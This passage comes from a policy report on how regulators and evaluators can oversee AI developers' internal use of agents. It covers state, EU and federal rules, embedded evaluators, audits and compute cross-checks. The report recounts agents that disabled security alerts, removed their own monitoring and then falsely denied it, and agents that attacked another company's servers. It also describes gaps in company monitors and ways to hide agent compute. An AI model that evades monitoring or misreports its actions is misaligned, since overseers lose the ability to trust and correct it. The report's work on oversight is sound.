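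All of these state laws face federal opposition. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has no chapter on internal use, so what it lets outsiders see depends on how several provisions fit together. Kwon and Casper analyzed those provisions as they stood in January 2026.

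The Act treats AI models separately from the systems that companies build around them. The rules for systems apply when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. An agent that a developer runs for its own staff in Paris can therefore be in service even if it is not on sale.

The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most here, refer only to placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but doesn't bind courts, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal agents almost always involve such a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most models that developers use internally would be covered.

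Recital 97 also contains an exception that weakens this conclusion. The model duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, provided that people's rights aren't affected. A model that schedules meetings clearly qualifies. If a model writes the training code for the next commercial product, a developer could argue that the work is internal because no customer deals with the model. A regulator could reply that the company couldn't offer the next product without the model, and this argument gets stronger as agents do more of the work.

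A developer might also claim the Act's research exemption, which covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read it narrowly, as protecting work such as deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study the result. On their reading, speeding up the development of commercial models is product work and doesn't qualify. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but they think it ends once staff rely on the system for real work. The limits of both exemptions remain untested.

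The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the model rules, determines how much detail regulators get. Signatories write a safety framework, which describes their processes at a high level, and a model report, which gives evaluation results and describes what the model can do. The model report is due when a company places the model on the market, so Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive only the framework for a model that stays internal.

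This is in tension with their reading of Recital 97. If putting an internal agent into service counts as placing its model on the market, the model report should be due as well. Otherwise, the model may be outside the rules altogether. Regulators could thus receive either the most detailed document required by any regime discussed here or almost nothing.

Signatories must update a model report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gained access to new tools. This suits internal systems better than a fixed schedule, but the company judges what is material, and it could treat each of twenty small changes as immaterial even if they were material together. The Code's incident rule is broader than the American ones. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, including before release, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would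 probably have required a report if the model was in scope.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy the strongest powers of any regime discussed here. Covered developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials could then test an unreleased model directly instead of reading a summary.

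The bill's penalties for internal use are much weaker. It would forbid companies to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as releasing the model or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so a company that never released a model would never face the ban. Kwon and Casper note that such a company could ignore the duty to take part for years before anyone found out, unless an employee spoke up. As mentioned earlier, the department would also have to know about a model before it could ask for it.

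The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on controls inside the companies. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

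An auditor with good access could learn more about internal agents than Cal OES does, but others would learn only what the auditor could see and pass on. A company that broke its promise would break the law only if it had made the same promise in its published framework, which California can enforce.

### One unreleased model under every regime

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with staff in New York and Paris, finishes training a model in December 2026. From January to March 2027, the model writes most of the company's training code. The company never sells the model and retires it on 31 March. Nobody is hurt, and the company treats it as a routine internal tool.

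| Regime | Who learns something | When | In how much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | About the end of March, on a three-monthly schedule | A summary of the company's risk assessments, which need not state what work the model does |
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | About the end of March, unless it accepts another schedule | The same kind of summary, which it may pass to other agencies |
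| EU, if the model counts as placed on the market | The European Commission | When staff in Paris begin to use it | A model report with evaluation results |
| EU, if the model falls under an exception | Nobody | Never | None about this model |
| Federal bill, if it became law | The Department of Energy | Whenever it asks, if it knows to ask | Code, training data and weights |
| White House Accord | The company's outside auditor | After the company hires one | Whatever the audit covers |

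The public would learn nothing about this model from any of these rules. It could read the company's framework, which describes general procedures, and see the company's name on New York's list. California's yearly report would appear in 2028 and leave the model out, because there was no critical safety incident.

If the company reported every six months, which it might call reasonable, officials in California would receive their first summary at the end of June. By then the company would be about to stop using the model, or would just have stopped. Officials could still use the summary to prepare for the next model, but only if the company had chosen to mention how much of its training code the earlier model was writing.

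If the company sold the model on 1 April instead of retiring it, it would have to publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It wouldn't have to disclose that it had already used the model for three months to build the model's successor.

An accident would show the differences between the laws more clearly. Suppose that in February some of the model's agents broke into another company's server and copied customer records. Under California's view of the Hugging Face attack, the developer would have nothing to report there, and probably nothing in New York, which uses the same definition. In Europe it would have to report the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the law there covered the model. The other company might detect the attack and go public, but it might not know whose agents were responsible.

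New York's office is best placed to improve on this result. If it required each summary to state what share of changes to the training software came from AI, and what share of the developer's computing went to internal agents, it would learn by the end of March that a model it did not know about was writing most of the code. California is due to receive recommendations on updating its law by 1 January 2027, but the Department of Technology has to consider only which models and companies the law should cover. The review does not include the meanings of "deploy", "extensively" and "critical safety incident".

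## Whether a developer's account of itself can be checked

Almost every figure on the use of agents inside AI developers comes from a company that sells agents. The company chooses what to measure, calculates the result and decides when to publish it, and sometimes its own model does the rating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* makes this criticism of OpenAI's study of Codex. Nobody outside OpenAI had verified any of the usage figures, and the company published them ahead of a possible IPO. The article also criticizes the study for ignoring whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. That criticism is unfair, since Johnston and colleagues report that management does encourage it, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for that too.

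### What can go wrong without anyone lying

A company can mislead people by choosing which correct number to publish. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. A developer could ask its staff about speed to impress investors, or about value to reassure regulators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

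In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Its central estimate, which appeared only in the private version, was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but Anthropic's own threshold was a doubling, and only readers of the private report could see how close the company thought it was.

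Rater bias is easier to check. Claude assigned the automation levels in Anthropic's index of AI-led research, but the index has only 378 task categories at its most detailed level, so a small team of people could regrade them by hand. They would need the internal records Claude used, and they shouldn't see Claude's ratings before they grade.

Partial coverage is harder to notice, because a figure can be exact for the tools it includes. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays covers most but not all of its researchers' agent use, and presumably leaves out agents being tested. To find what is missing, an outsider would need a complete list of the company's tools and accounts, or a total from another source, such as computing records.

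A published figure can also change what people do. The Next Web describes a leaderboard at Meta that tracks how many tokens each team consumes. The leaderboard gives teams a reason to use more tokens whether or not the extra work is useful, so a rise in the figure might mean only that teams are competing.

For an early warning system, the worst of these problems is that a company publishing voluntarily can stop. If it stops after a bad quarter, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding the results or has changed its priorities. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to reporting specific measures on specific dates, and someone outside the company would have to see the figures even when the public doesn't.

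### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with access to its systems and records. In its September plan, Anthropic proposed to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measures the company had just published, including how it allocates computing. This would largely solve the problem of a developer staying silent when a figure worsens, provided that the evaluators are allowed to announce the change.

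The first partner was the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

METR has gone further in practice. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a 2025 pilot, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). When METR found the February 2026 report's argument about AI research inadequate, Anthropic was expected to revise the public version. METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could compare them. The table compares the terms of three more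 recent pieces of work.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misaligned AI, published 20 October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | It could veto the whole review or redact any part, and redacted nothing |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research, published 5 November | Internal benchmark scores, measurements from training runs, figures on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews | It could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
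| Embedded team of six, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | It has no veto over the risk analysis but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |

The terms in the first row come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call their review relatively lightweight. Nothing was redacted from the review with the least access, while a great deal was redacted from the assessment with the most. This is roughly what one should expect, because an evaluator who sees only a polished report has few secrets to give away. The public therefore doesn't automatically learn more when an evaluator has deeper access.

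News reports emphasise different parts of the embedded team's terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) leads with its power to redact. Both are correct, since Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its verdict but can withhold some of the reasons for it.

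As a safeguard, METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. In its November assessment, METR included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

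The access still produced facts that outsiders could not have found. Brinsa points to the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, including models the company never released, which any list of known lead times has to leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimated pace of improvement from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change.

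METR's assessment had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Not everyone on its team agreed with the main estimate. Another team could not repeat the assessment from what METR published, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests important alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

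Evaluators have also attacked the companies' monitoring systems to see whether they would catch a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and in October METR reported on similar work at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The evaluators found gaps in the monitoring at both companies. Any count of incidents that depends on such monitoring is therefore a minimum, even if the company reports it honestly.

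In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders have much to verify yet. She objects that companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to audits of whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to checks on how much agents are used, because an evaluator with the logs can count agents, hours and unreviewed changes without a theory of loss of control.

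Embedded evaluators also bring a security risk, because a thief who can't get into an AI developer may find it easier to get into its evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Grading audits, and auditing people

Access of this kind varies so much that readers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, launched an auditing organisation called AVERI in January 2026 with a framework he wrote with 47 co-authors. The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). The levels describe the rigour of the audit, not the company's safety, so an AAL-4 audit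 could still find that a company is unsafe.

Bodkin and colleagues explain that, from AAL-2 upwards, auditors should have deep access for months, examine governance and security as well as the AI systems, and interview staff about how things work in practice. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were long enough and included interviews, but covered only one question, about the pace of research. AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to AI systems and documents but doesn't require access to the underlying code or the people who wrote it.

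None of these schemes tests whether staff understand what their agents produce, as comprehension audits are meant to do. This omission directly affects Anthropic's index, because Claude can "lead" a task while a person only supervises and approves the result, possibly without understanding it.

In a comprehension audit, staff must explain their work without help from AI. The auditors first study the chosen contribution, then call in the people responsible at short notice to prevent cramming. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI only to find and display their work, and they must say when an answer rests on something they learned afterwards. No single person has to know everything, but each important aspect needs at least one person who can explain it.

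The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough to fail. A failure would hold up releases, including use inside the company, so if staff can't explain the dataset behind a new model, their colleagues can't use the model. Covering internal use is the main difference from rules that apply only when a product goes on sale. Missing the meeting brings the same hold, and an appeal doesn't lift it. After repeated failures, the company would also have to withdraw earlier releases.

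Auditors can't examine everything, so the paper calculates how many randomly chosen audits they need to find at least one failure. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding one in n audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
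| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly find at least one failure at a company whose staff no longer understand 25% of their own work. If the failure rate were 5%, the audits would find none about four times in ten, and finding one failure wouldn't establish the rate.

Nobody has tried this at an AI developer, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading needs refinement from real use. Their evidence that understanding is slipping comes from public AI projects at 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the overall early 2024 rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Fewer comments might mean cleaner code, and developers' private code could be better or worse. Enforcement also has a weak point, because the auditors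 monitor compliance but the company's own research leaders are responsible for stopping the work.

### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

An employee may use a system every day that an evaluator never thinks to ask about. SB 53, a California law, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such warnings. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings.

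SB 53's conditions for protection may exclude an engineer who trains models and notices that agents now make decisions no one reads, because managing that risk isn't part of the engineer's job. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, and handing research over to agents is not against the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

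That last omission mattered in October. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

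Outsiders can't settle this without the messages and the policy. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. OpenAI has a fair point that no company can give outsiders deep access if its staff decide for themselves what to share. But an evaluator depends on people speaking freely in interviews, and they will speak less freely if they think they could be fired for doing it the wrong way. This harm occurs even if the dismissals were justified, unless OpenAI makes clear what staff may tell an evaluator.

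Outside scrutiny of OpenAI continued despite the dispute. METR published its critical findings on the company's monitoring on 22 October, less than two weeks after the announcement.

### Bad news that companies publish themselves

OpenAI also disclosed embarrassing incidents of its own that month. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two. On 3 October, an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program to a new system had removed the connection to its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not.

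OpenAI published the details by 20 October and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. In both cases the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard, and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI also revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it does not hide everything unflattering. Anthropic told investors that it had met its own AI R&D threshold, and let METR publish the view that this may have happened months earlier.

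These cases are evidence of candour, but it is hard to know how strong. Outsiders can count only the incidents that companies disclose, and the German wiki episode, which OpenAI reportedly didn't disclose, suggests that there are others. A company may also find it easier to be candid about a couple of agents that behaved strangely than about routine figures, such as the share of its training code that nobody reads.

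The incidents also show that a company can give an incomplete account in good faith. If an agent can remove its own monitoring and deny having done so, the company's records may have gaps that its managers don't know about. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

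### Checking reported use against computing

An agent that disables its monitoring still uses chips, so computing records offer a check that doesn't depend on what agents or staff write down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports 100,000 hours of agent work a day and an average agent-hour uses 0.2 chip-hours. The agents should account for 20,000 chip-hours. If the cluster's records show 35,000 chip-hours spent on running models internally, the other 15,000 need an explanation. They might come from test agents, chatbots or a tool the report left out.

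The evaluator can't tell from the totals which it is, but does know what to ask about. The 0.2 has to come from the evaluator's own measurements, because if the true figure is 0.35, nothing is missing. The figure will also change with each new model, because larger models need more computing for every token.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful measure, the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to the models it uses for privileged tasks, averaged over the previous month. They would accept it in chip-hours, tokens or raw computing operations. An evaluator given the share in two of these units could compare them, and a company would find it harder to misstate both consistently than to misstate one.

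A company could still hide agents' work by labeling it as something else, such as training, since reinforcement learning also runs many agents. To catch this, the evaluator would have to pick jobs at random and check what they did. Total computing use is harder to fake when a developer rents its chips, because the supplier has its own usage and billing records.

Bodkin and colleagues rely on the same idea. They accept that a secret project could escape their audits, but expect the company's ordinary procedures to record it if it obtained large amounts of computing. This works well for training runs but less well for a few hundred agents making small changes to important software.

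### Access by permission

All the checks so far except the law on whistleblowers need the developer's consent, so the objection that they rest on goodwill is correct for 2026. Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is a smaller problem than their dependence on them for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its criteria that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But anyone who wants to study Anthropic's internal agents needs its permission, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings might worry about not being invited back.

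Evaluators can rely somewhat on a company's goodwill once it has made public promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and people would notice if either ended it, but not if it quietly refused more requests. Evaluators could reduce that risk by publishing the number of requests a company refused, much as METR already discloses when a company has redacted its findings.

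Compulsory checks would be more reliable. Anthropic has called for governments to require embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord's auditors are due to start work within weeks. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would not need Anthropic's consent, but it would produce evidence from one point in time rather than regular figures. Illinois has gone furthest in law. From 1 January 2028, large developers there must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The developer presumably chooses the auditor, since it commissions the audit. Bodkin and colleagues consider compulsory audits a strong protection against conflicts of interest when the developer has no say over who carries them out. The Illinois requirement is also more than a year away, and if time horizons keep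 doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 12 times as long by then.
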